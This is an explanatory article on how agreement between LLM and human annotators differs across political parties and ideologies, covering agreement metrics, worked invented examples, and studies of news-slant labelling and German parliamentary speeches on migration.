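# Differences in language model judgments of texts from different political ideologies, and how they are measured

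## What a gap in agreement is and what can cause it

Annotation means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed set, under written rules. Political scientists have long used trained readers to do this, for instance to measure how hostile a party's speeches are towards migrants. Many now use a large language model (LLM) instead, a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. In several studies, the model's labels match human labels better for some parties or ideologies than for others. The reason is often unclear. The model may be biased towards one side, one side's texts may be harder to label, or the human labels may be inaccurate.

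In a typical task from 2018, the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had ten people read 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos. The readers labeled each statement's stance on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to four LLMs. One of the statements is "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." One reader might take "modern" to mean openness and "objective" to mean tighter selection, while another might consider the whole sentence a platitude and mark it neutral.

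The codebook is the set of definitions and rules that annotators, human or model, use to label texts. The reference label is the human label with which researchers compare the model's, usually a majority vote or an expert's decision. If the model matches the reference label on 84% of one party's texts and 66% of another's, the agreement gap is 18 percentage points.

Besides researchers, platforms use LLM labels to flag harmful posts, and AI developers have one model judge the output of another, as Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) describe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents an automated evaluation of ChatGPT's political bias. Anthropic had its Claude models grade answers for political even-handedness and, according to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a second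 grader to check the results.

On platforms the stakes are more immediate, because a label can decide whether a post stays up. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would shift more of its content enforcement to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals of disabled accounts, and that it was testing the systems for bias. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools build on LLMs. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that by November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta answered that claims of enforcement by political affiliation were baseless, and that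 in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. That average doesn't show whether the systems treat political sides equally, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more of them against one side.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which is scatter caused by ambiguous wording or chance in a model's output, from systematic error, which runs in a predictable direction. Either can distort a later statistical analysis, even when accuracy is high. Systematic error that follows party lines is especially problematic when comparing parties. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Party B is harsher about migrants than Party A. A model that labels Party B's statements as a little harsher than they are will produce that finding even if the two parties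 are equally harsh.

Ideological bias here means a change in the model's judgment that results from a text's political side and that the task does not justify. The task matters because a party's name can be informative. For example, someone who wants to know what a party intends by an "objective" policy may reasonably consult its record. But if the codebook covers only the words on the page, the name should make no difference.

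### Three meanings of a text's ideology

"Right-wing texts" can mean texts by right-wing authors, texts that argue for right-wing positions, or texts about right-wing people. Studies of agreement gaps use all three meanings, and the results are not interchangeable.

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of how language researchers study viewpoints, finds that they use "ideology" to mean a position in a debate (pro-Israel or pro-Palestine), a place on the left-right spectrum, or a party affiliation. The review distinguishes ideology, a stable system of ideas that a group shares across topics, from stance, one author's position towards one target, such as a politician, a policy or a claim. Inferring ideology from stance therefore requires an extra assumption, for instance that people who oppose stricter border control are on the left.

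A text can fall into different political groups depending on how it is classified, as in this example from *Stance Detection* (2023): "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" Suppose a Republican who dislikes Donald Trump wrote it. It is a Republican text if classified by its author's side, an anti-Trump text if classified by the position it argues, and a text about a Republican if classified by the people it discusses. If a model mislabels it, a study that classifies texts by author will count the error among Republican texts, while a study that classifies them by position will count it among anti-Trump texts.

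The sentence can also mislead annotators, because its sentiment (emotional tone) is positive while its stance towards Trump is negative. A model that labels tone when the codebook specifies stance will mislabel gleeful criticism and gloomy support. If one side writes more of either, more of the errors will be in that side's texts.

### How to measure agreement

Every measure here uses the same counts. For each label, *human* is the number of texts to which the humans gave it, *model* is the number to which the model gave it, and *both* is the number to which both gave it. *N* is the total number of texts. The formulas below for accuracy, recall and F1 follow *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024), with simpler names.

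| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | sum of *both* over all labels ÷ *N* | Share of texts on which model and humans agree |
| Recall of a label | *both* ÷ *human* | Share of the humans' cases that the model finds |
| Precision of a label | *both* ÷ *model* | Share of the model's cases that the humans confirm |
| F1 of a label | 2 × *both* ÷ (*model* + *human*) | Recall and precision in one number |
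| Macro F1 | plain average of the labels' F1 scores | Counts a rare label as much as a common one |
| Weighted F1 | average of the F1 scores, weighted by *human* | Counts common labels more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance | 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level |
| Signed error of a label | *model* ÷ *N* − *human* ÷ *N* | Direction and size of over- or undercounting |

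Opitz shows that macro F1 treats all labels equally only in part, although researchers often choose it for that purpose. The precision of one label depends on how common the other labels are, so macro F1 changes with the label mix (the share of each reference label within a group of texts), as does weighted F1. Macro recall, the plain average of the labels' recalls, does not change as long as the model's error rates on each label stay the same. Two different formulas are also called "macro F1", and their results can differ by as much as 0.5.

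Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If two annotators each give one of two labels to *N* texts, there are 2*N* labels. If *a* of these are "hostile" and *b* are "supportive", the disagreement expected by chance is 2*ab* ÷ (2*N* × (2*N* − 1)). This number is small when nearly all labels are the same, so a few actual disagreements are enough to lower alpha. For example, if two people each mark 10 of 100 texts as hostile and only 4 of those texts are the same, they agree on 88 texts, but alpha is only 0.34. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recoded texts from 14 political science studies. In four of them, where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, human coders agreed more than 85% of the time while alpha stayed below 0.45. If a party is rarely hostile, the labels for its texts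 can therefore have high accuracy and a low alpha.

Signed error is the simplest measure in the table and probably the one that studies of political texts most need. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports some large signed errors. Humans labeled 67.5% of a set of tweets about abortion as against abortion. With a neutrally worded prompt, the LLM Zephyr gave only 27.9% that label, a signed error of −39.6 points, and Mistral and Qwen each gave it to 43.9%. All three models put more tweets in the no-stance category than humans did. On hate speech, Mistral erred in the opposite direction, labeling 75.2% of texts as hateful when humans labeled 43.0% that way.

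The abortion result is not enough evidence of ideological bias. The paper's term for it is "neutrality bias", a tendency to choose the neutral label, which can arise without any dislike of abortion's opponents. But if most of those opponents vote for one party, most of the errors will be in that party's tweets.

### Unequal accuracy without political bias

A hypothetical model labels texts about migrants as supportive or hostile. It labels 90% of supportive texts and 60% of hostile texts correctly, whoever wrote them, and its input doesn't include the author's party. It labels 100 texts from each of two parties. Party A's include 80 supportive texts and Party B's include 20, and the rest are hostile.

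| Invented example 1 | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive texts the model gets right | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Hostile texts the model gets right | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| **Accuracy** | **84%** | **66%** |
| Macro recall | 75% | 75% |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Hostile share, human labels | 20% | 80% |
| Hostile share, model labels | 20% | 50% |
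| Signed error for "hostile" | 0 points | −30 points |

Accuracy is 18 points higher for Party A, and the F1 scores and alpha are also higher. The gap arises because the model recognises hostility less reliably than support, and Party B's texts contain more hostility. A reader who saw only these scores could wrongly conclude that the model understands Party A better or favours it. The signed error also differs between the parties. It happens to be zero for Party A because 8 mistakes in one direction cancel 8 in the other.

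Researchers who study algorithmic fairness call this situation "label shift". Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, define it as two groups differing in how common each label is, while items with a given label look alike in both groups. They show that even the best possible predictor will not in general perform equally well on different groups, so unequal performance is weak evidence that a model is unfair. Their remedy, applied here, is to pool all the texts, reweight them to match Party B's label mix, and measure the model's accuracy on the reweighted texts. That accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, exactly Party B's own score, so party makes no difference once the label mix is the same.

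The method makes assumptions that may not hold for real speeches. Party B's hostile texts might be more ironic or more guarded than Party A's, which would leave a gap in agreement even if both parties' texts had the same mix of labels. The model might also infer the party from vocabulary and adjust its labels, and then the label mix would not explain the whole gap. The calculation assumes that the reference labels are correct.

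The model can still do harm even though it has no political bias. It misses 40% of hostile texts, and 32 of the 40 it misses come from Party B. The parties' hostile shares are 60 points apart in the human labels but only 30 points apart in the model's, so a researcher who relied on the model would find half the real difference between the parties.

### Equal accuracy with errors in opposite directions

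The reverse can also happen. In a second invented example, each party has 50 supportive and 50 hostile texts, and the model judges Party A leniently and Party B harshly.

| Invented example 2 | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive texts the model gets right | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Hostile texts the model gets right | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Macro F1 and weighted F1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
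| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hostile share, human labels | 50% | 50% |
| Hostile share, model labels | 30% | 70% |
| **Signed error for "hostile"** | **−20 points** | **+20 points** |

Accuracy, both F1 scores and alpha are identical for the two parties. The signed error over all 200 texts is zero, because the model labels exactly half of them hostile, as the humans do. The difference between the parties is visible only in the signed error for each party, or in the recall of each label within each party.

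In a comparison of the parties the two errors add up instead of cancelling. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which concerns studies where LLMs stand in for human participants, gives the algebra for a regression on political affiliation. Let *Z* be 0 for Party A and 1 for Party B, and let *e* be the model's value minus the human value. In a large sample,

estimated difference = true difference + Cov(*Z*, *e*) ÷ Var(*Z*).

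In the example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the variance of *Z* is 0.25, so the estimate is off by 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. The human labels show no difference between the parties, but in the model's labels Party B appears 40 points more hostile. Smaller errors bias the estimate proportionally less, but in a study looking for a difference of five points, errors of only 2.5 points in each direction are enough to produce a false one.

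The second table doesn't prove that the model reacted to the parties themselves. It may have reacted to tone, if Party A expresses its hostility politely and Party B expresses its support bluntly.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A gap in agreement can come from the model's own leaning. An LLM learns which words tend to appear together. Vallejo Vera and Driggers argue that if far-right parties are often mentioned alongside discriminatory practices in its training text, the model will associate the two, and this association may affect its labels. The most direct check is to change only the party name on a statement. If the label changes, the name caused the change. The model could still have a leaning even if the label stays the same, because a leaning could also respond to the position a text argues for.

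Another check is to test a different model on the same texts and human reference labels. If the gap shrinks or changes direction, the texts and labels cannot fully explain it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that models differ in their patterns of error, so a research result can depend on which model the researcher picked. A gap that persists across models is harder to interpret, because it may come from the texts or from a leaning that the models share because they learned from similar material.

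A model with no political leaning can still cause a gap by applying its own definition of a label. Definitions of similar concepts differ: an insult to another player may count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech under a definition that requires a protected group. When Casanova and colleagues tested nine models on five sets of texts labelled for toxicity and similar concepts, improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. If a model's definition of "hostile" is broader than the codebook's, it will wrongly label more texts from the side that uses rough language, and rewriting the instructions may not help much.

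Differences between two parties' texts can cause a gap in agreement. The most obvious difference is their mix of labels, but the texts can also differ in how hard they are to label. A long speech may contain several positions when the codebook allows only one label. An ironic remark means the opposite of its literal wording. A speaker may quote a slur to condemn it, and a model that relies on the slur will label the speech hostile.

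Topic can mislead models in a similar way. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and LLM labels for political news and found that models without extra training on human labels overstated how strongly an article's sentiment towards a topic signals its ideology, though they got the direction right on clearly partisan topics. Relying too heavily on sentiment would cause few errors for a party that discusses its usual topics in its usual tone, and more for one that departs from them.

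Agreement scores alone do not show what causes a gap, but reading the model's errors by hand can. For example, a reader may find that the model's mistakes on one party's texts cluster on irony or quotation, and that similar passages from the other party lead to the same mistakes.

The human labels can also cause a gap in agreement, because coders have political views of their own and party names affect their judgments too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the social sciences' distinction between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. Researchers usually defend LLM judgments by showing that they correlate with human ones, but this proves little if the human judgments are not valid. If the coders are prejudiced, a fairer model would show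 a gap that a model copying their prejudices would not.

When a model and a human disagree, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow more than one defensible answer. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a comparison with a single set of human labels cannot separate these cases. Comparing humans with one another can help. If they disagree more about Party B's texts than about Party A's, and by about as much as the model disagrees with them, the gap is no reason to single out the model. But this check can fail, because coders who share a political outlook may agree closely and make the same mistakes.

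## News articles labelled left, centre or right

AllSides, an American company, rates the political leaning of news outlets and articles as left, centre or right. Researchers have used its ratings as reference labels to test how well LLMs recognise articles from each side. Several models recognise right-wing articles better than left-wing ones, which they more often label as centre. Ideology here means the slant of the article, although some datasets use the slant of its outlet instead.

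### GPT-3.5 and the Bias Tendency Index

*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, on two collections of AllSides articles. FlipBias contains 1,022 triples, each with one left, one centre and one right article about the same event. Because the events match, a difference in the model's results between the sides is unlikely to come from which events each side covered. Article Bias Prediction (ABP) contains more than 30,000 articles, each labelled with a topic.

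The prompt contained the whole article and an instruction to label it left, right, center or uncertain. "Center" meant no obvious political leaning, and "uncertain" meant a leaning that the model could not determine. The prompt gave no criteria for judging an article left-leaning or right-leaning.

GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of only 26.2% on FlipBias. The other scores in the same table fit a two-way task, in which an article is either slanted (left or right) or not, and "uncertain" counts as not slanted. Precision was 89.0% and recall 15.4%, so GPT-3.5 was usually right when it labelled an article slanted, but it found fewer than one in six of the slanted articles. The low F1 score therefore reflects how rarely the model labelled articles slanted, and does not show whether it confused left with right.

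GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5% of the left articles in FlipBias as centre, but a smaller share of the right articles. It also labelled right articles correctly much more often than left articles. The pattern was the same for ABP.

To summarise such errors, Lin and colleagues define two versions of a Bias Tendency Index (BTI):

BTI-1 = (left articles labelled centre ÷ all left articles) − (right articles labelled centre ÷ all right articles)

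BTI-2 = (centre articles labelled right ÷ all centre articles) − (centre articles labelled left ÷ all centre articles)

They interpret a positive value of either as evidence that the model leans left. They reason that a person on the left finds left-wing views normal, and so mistakes a left-wing article for a centrist one and a centrist article for a right-wing one.

For GPT-3.5 on FlipBias, BTI-1 was 0.06. Since the left share was 60.5%, the right share must have been about 54.5%:

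0.605 − 0.545 = 0.06

GPT-3.5 labelled more than half of each side's articles as centre, roughly 618 of the 1,022 left articles and 557 of the 1,022 right ones. The difference of about 61 articles is small compared with the number labelled centre on either side. BTI-2 was only 0.01, so the model's errors on centre articles went almost equally in both directions.

### Leaning or inability

To infer a political leaning from these errors, Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that LLMs have a political bias "rather than an overall inability to judge articles' political leaning". That assumption is hard to accept for GPT-3.5, given its recall of 15.4%.

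Lin and colleagues' attempts to remove the bias give more reason for doubt. When they added a sentence telling the model to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, BTI-1 fell from 0.06 to 0.01, but recall also fell, from 15.4% to 6.7%. A model that labels every article centre has a BTI-1 of zero, so the index can improve because the model has stopped detecting slant. They acknowledge that this kind of prompt reduces accuracy.

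In another attempt, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on 300 articles, all labelled "left". The resulting model had learned only to answer "left", so it gave every centre article that label. Its BTI-2 was −1.00, which is the strongest possible right-wing leaning under the paper's convention.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) compared four models on ABP and found that Google's Gemini-2.5-flash mislabelled left articles the most and right articles the least. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Gemini is closer to the right, because it recognises the right's language best. Lin and colleagues had interpreted the same pattern in GPT-3.5 as a sign of a left-wing model that treats left-wing writing as normal. Both explanations are plausible, and the labelling errors alone aren't enough to choose between them.

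Lin and colleagues looked for separate evidence of a political leaning. They cite earlier work in which ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers to political orientation tests. They also had GPT-3.5 continue FlipBias articles from their openings, and checked whether each continuation was more similar to the left or the right article about the same event. With openings of 20 to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words), between 53% and 55% of the continuations that matched either side matched the left. With openings of 320 tokens, 41% did. A second similarity measure gave an even split for the shortest openings and 58% left for the longest. This is weak evidence for a leaning, since the result depends on the length of the opening and on the similarity measure.

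The experiment found two differences between the articles that could explain the labelling errors without any political leaning in the model. Left articles in FlipBias are longer, averaging 1,111 tokens against 794 for right articles, and their slanted sentences tend to come late. Lin and colleagues use these differences to explain the continuations, but they matter just as much for the labels. A model that gives extra weight to the opening of an article, or that judges the text as a whole, would find less slant in a long article that begins neutrally. Left articles may also be subtler in other ways, such as by expressing a view through the choice of people they quote. Rerunning the test with the slanted sentences moved to the front would show how much their position matters.

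The results by topic also fit an explanation based on the texts. Lin and colleagues sorted the FlipBias articles into 152 groups by theme and computed the index for each group. Among the more common themes, BTI-1 ranged from +0.44 to −0.58. It was +0.31 for articles about President Obama's policies and +0.29 for articles calling for stricter immigration rules. Four of the five lowest values were for themes about Donald Trump, and the lowest was for media coverage of his administration.

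Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may lean right on Trump and left on most other subjects. Another explanation is that left-wing articles about Trump in those years were openly hostile and so easy to recognise. The groups are also small, and the one with the lowest value has 70 articles, so each side's share is based on a few dozen at most.

### Labels for outlets and labels for articles

The human labels are a third possible source of the gap. Lin and colleagues treat them as unbiased and list this assumption among the study's limitations. The risk of bias depends largely on whether people rated each outlet, with all of its articles given that rating, or read and rated every article.

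Descriptions of the AllSides data conflict on whether labels are assigned to each article or inferred from its source. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Upasana Chatterjee writes that in-house experts label individual articles after several rounds of review. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, write that ABP infers an article's label from its source. Zhang and colleagues describe the three sides in FlipBias as coverage by left, centre and right outlets.

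If the labels do come from outlets, even a reader who labels every article correctly could appear biased. Suppose that 50% of the articles from left outlets and 44% of those from right outlets have no slant. The reader would label those articles centre, which gives a BTI-1 of 0.06, the same as GPT-3.5's score.

An outlet's slant can also vary by subject. *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses LLMs to label individual articles from ten large news publishers. The paper gives the example of the Wall Street Journal, which may look neutral overall but lean Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. Human annotators read the model's answer and judge whether it is reasonable. This does not measure agreement independently, because seeing the answer first may influence them. Wang and colleagues chose this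 method because people who label the lean of a whole article independently often disagree.

Ceron and colleagues provide a better test, using 4,434 articles from the 94 most-visited US news outlets of 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a student settled their disagreements. By these ratings, 60% of the articles were neutral, so an article often had no clear slant even if its outlet did.

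The researchers then tested two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, on 2,923 of the articles. The shares and signed errors below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers reported.

| | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in the test, by human label | 1,148 | 1,148 | 627 |
| Recall, Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 90% | 73% |
| Recall, Gemma4-31B | 50% | 91% | 68% |
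| Share of all articles, human labels | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Share of all articles, Qwen3.5-27B | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| Signed error, Qwen3.5-27B | −16 points | +18 points | −2 points |
| Signed error, Gemma4-31B | −16 points | +21 points | −5 points |

Both models miss about half of the left articles and less than a third of the right ones. People rated these articles one by one, so labels copied from outlets cannot have caused this difference. Recall is computed separately for each label, so the label mix cannot explain it either. Qwen3.5 labels 1.2 articles as left for every one it labels as right, compared with 1.8 in the human labels.

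Several explanations remain. The left articles may be milder, with more ratings of 3 and fewer of 1. Comparing articles equally far from the midpoint would test this. The annotators may also have noticed left-wing slant more readily than other readers would. Finally, the prompt may have contributed, because it listed partisan terms for the models to look for, including "death tax" on the right and "estate tax" on the left. "Estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so an article that uses it can sound neutral.

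A second test by Ceron and colleagues suggests that the gap between left and right depends on how openly a text takes a position. They collected 200 web documents and had annotators record whether each supported or opposed eight policies, such as restrictive migration policy, then converted those positions into left or right. The two models together identified 81% of the left documents and 89% of the right ones, compared with 59% and 75% of the news articles. The gap on the web documents was 8 points, half the gap on the news articles, but it could be due to chance because there were only 81 left and 64 right documents.

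The same study points to training data as a possible reason for a leaning in the models. In the training data of three open model families, documents classified as left-leaning outnumbered those classified as right-leaning by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The positions in the data also correlated strongly with those the models expressed. A model trained on more left-wing text might treat left-wing wording as ordinary. Ceron and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and they did not test whether the training data causes the labelling errors. Their count probably understates the imbalance, because the models that classified the documents miss many left-wing texts.

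### Errors that change direction with the topic

Zhang and colleagues gave four models ABP articles on five topics and counted each model's rightward and leftward errors. The direction of a model's errors varied by topic, which suggests that the errors do not reflect one consistent leaning. The scores below are the difference between the two counts, scaled so that positive values mean more rightward errors. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

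| Topic | Articles | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4,232 | 0.23* | 0.20* | 0.15* | 0.48* |
| Race and racism | 421 | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 1,136 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.12* | 0.23* |
| LGBT | 282 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | 0.27* |
| Abortion | 251 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

All four models made more rightward errors on elections, and three of them made significantly more leftward errors on race. The number of articles from each side could produce this difference between topics even if the models had no political bias. If a topic has 300 right articles and 100 left ones, a model that mislabels 30% of each makes 90 leftward errors and 30 rightward ones. Its score is −0.5, although its error rate is the same for both sides.

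The definition of the score also treats left and right articles differently. Zhang and colleagues describe a rightward error as a left or centre article labelled right, and a leftward error as a right article labelled left or centre, so labelling a slanted article "centre" counts as an error only if the article is from the right. If the calculation follows that wording, a model that often answers "centre" will get a negative score whatever its politics. Gemini labelled slanted articles "centre" more often than the other models did, and it has the lowest score on all five topics. The researchers also write that they removed the centre articles before the test, which is inconsistent with counting centre articles labelled right as errors.

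The differences between models are more informative, because all four labelled the same articles. GPT-4o-mini has the highest score on every topic, and on LGBT issues its errors lean significantly in the opposite direction from Gemini's. The texts and the human labels can't explain that difference, so it must come from the models, but it could reflect how readily each one answers "centre" rather than a political leaning.

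### Whether models rely on tone more than humans do

A model that judges slant mainly by emotional language would catch it in angry articles but miss it in calm ones. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, found signs of this in how models judged news headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Three researchers labelled each text as unbiased, biased against one side or the other, or one of four other options. GPT-5, given no examples, agreed with them on 55.3% of 2,961 texts. Its Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 among the human annotators.

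Banik and colleagues then read through the errors. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model they trained on the human labels, classified the sentence "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine. It also treated headlines quoting the Israeli prime minister as if the outlet shared his view. GPT-5 handled texts with several actors better but tended to answer "unbiased" when a text was nuanced. The human annotators paid attention to who was speaking and what the text left out. If left-wing outlets express more of their slant through whom they quote and what they leave out, models will label more of their articles centre.

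Those findings come from reading examples, whereas Chatterjee measured the influence of tone across 9,830 AllSides articles. The study compares labels given to the same articles by AllSides experts, GPT-4o-mini, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on up to 2,000 expert labels, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

1. Llama lists the people, organisations and ideas in an article and scores the article's tone towards each, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). A related model links them to AllSides topics, which gives a tone score for each topic.
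2. The labels become numbers: 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right.
3. A statistical method called double machine learning separates the influence of tone from the influence of subject matter.
4. The calculation runs once for each set of labels, with the same tone scores every time.

The third step deals with an obvious difficulty. Articles on some topics may be both more negative and more often left-wing, and then tone and label would go together even if tone had no influence. Double machine learning therefore makes two predictions from the topics an article covers, one for its label and one for its tone. It subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and estimates how the leftover label changes with the leftover tone:

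label − predicted label = effect × (tone − predicted tone) + noise

The models that make predictions for an article are trained on other articles, so they can't memorise it. Six topics had a statistically significant effect in all four sets of labels. The figures show how many categories the label moves when the tone towards a topic becomes more positive by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation).

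| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

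Humans and models agree on the direction of every effect. For example, both label an article further right if it is warm towards Trump and further left if it is warm towards Obama. For Trump, the effects in models without fine-tuning are 2.0 and 2.5 times the experts'. For the other five topics they are between 1.1 and 1.5 times as large, and the uncertainty ranges of humans and models overlap. Chatterjee writes that models without fine-tuning overstate the effects "roughly two- to threefold", but among these six topics that is true only of Trump. Fine-tuning brings the effects close to the human ones.

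An earlier version of *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, published in the proceedings of a student workshop in July 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. It covers 1,265 articles and finds no significant effect of tone in the expert labels. Most of the significant effects appear in the fine-tuned model, and Chatterjee argues that fine-tuning taught the model to infer ideology from tone, a shortcut that humans do not use. According to a note in that version, the sample grew after submission and the new results are not included, so the analysis of 9,830 articles is the later one.

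The larger sample explains much of the change. The number of articles about Trump rose from 233 to 1,424, and an effect of 0.043 is hard to detect in a few hundred articles. One of the fine-tuned model's significant effects in the workshop version came from a group of topics that appeared in only 22 articles. The main analysis also changed from groups of topics to single topics. The later results deserve more weight, and they indicate that fine-tuning partly reduces the problem rather than causing it.

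Even the result for Trump has more than one explanation. Llama produced both the tone scores and one set of labels, so the way it processes text could strengthen the link between the two. That would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's effect is also twice the experts'. Alternatively, the experts may take account of an article's outlet, which the models have to infer from the text. Experts who know that an article comes from a left-wing outlet have less need to judge it by its tone. Chatterjee lists such knowledge among the influences the analysis leaves out.

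If GPT-3.5 relied heavily on an article's tone towards Trump, it would easily recognise hostile left-wing articles, which could also help to explain its unusual Trump results.

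## German parliamentary speeches about migrants

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz et al., 2025) found that LLMs sometimes attribute hostile views about migrants to speakers who are criticizing those views. This error led two models to greatly overstate the hostility of the Greens and the Left party, which are among the parties most supportive of migrants. The study uses the speaker's party as the measure of a text's ideology.

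### The speeches and their labels

The speeches come from the Reichstag and its successor, the Bundestag, and run from 1867 to June 2025. Kostikova and colleagues searched them for 32 German words for migrants, including those for refugees, foreigners and expellees, and found about 63,000 sentences. Each sentence forms a passage together with the three sentences before it and the three after it. There are four labels:

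- solidarity, if the speaker supports migrants or is willing to share resources with them
- anti-solidarity, if the speaker wants to exclude migrants or restrict what they receive
- mixed, if the speaker does both
- none, if the passage takes no position or is about something else

For example, a speaker who says that the economy needs qualified immigration expresses solidarity, and one who blames refugees for a rise in stabbings expresses anti-solidarity. Finer labels divide both categories by the speaker's reasoning, such as need, shared belonging or economic contribution.

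Trained student assistants labelled 2,184 passages, and the majority label became the reference label. Five of them labelled 1,428 passages for an earlier study, *Fine-Grained Detection of Solidarity for Women and Migrants* (Kostikova, Paassen and colleagues, 2024), and four of them later labelled another 756 from the 1860s to the 1950s. On the first batch, their Cohen's kappa was 0.62, and they almost never confused solidarity with anti-solidarity. They disagreed more often about whether a passage took a position and whether a hostile passage also contained some support. Agreement on the older passages was lower, at 0.47, but this does not affect the results by party, which start in 1990.

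The models did not receive the speaker's name or party, and the annotators' guidelines don't list party among the columns of the file they worked in. But the passages sometimes reveal the party. In 2017, for instance, one speaker explained what "we" as the CDU/CSU parliamentary group opposed. Humans and models could therefore guess some speakers' parties, and the study can't rule out that these guesses influenced the labels.

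### Results by party

The party comparison covers 975 passages and four models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. Each cell shows weighted F1, then macro F1.

| Party | Passages | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | 109 | 0.921 / 0.705 | 0.829 / 0.378 | 0.826 / 0.511 | 0.703 / 0.345 |
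| Greens | 142 | 0.851 / 0.604 | 0.813 / 0.462 | 0.757 / 0.453 | 0.665 / 0.370 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 199 | 0.753 / 0.533 | 0.687 / 0.454 | 0.682 / 0.440 | 0.665 / 0.437 |
| FDP (liberal) | 82 | 0.719 / 0.565 | 0.696 / 0.576 | 0.738 / 0.617 | 0.615 / 0.473 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 322 | 0.672 / 0.575 | 0.678 / 0.572 | 0.631 / 0.553 | 0.662 / 0.567 |
| AfD (far right) | 121 | 0.806 / 0.419 | 0.757 / 0.423 | 0.791 / 0.535 | 0.770 / 0.381 |

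Whether GPT-5 does well on AfD speeches depends on the measure. Its macro F1 of 0.419 is its lowest for any party, but its weighted F1 of 0.806 is its third highest. Human annotators labelled only 8 of the AfD's 121 passages as solidarity, so the F1 for that label makes up about a quarter of macro F1 but only 7% of weighted F1. GPT-5 labelled three AfD passages as solidarity. Even if all three are correct, it missed the other five, so its F1 for the label is at most 0.55.

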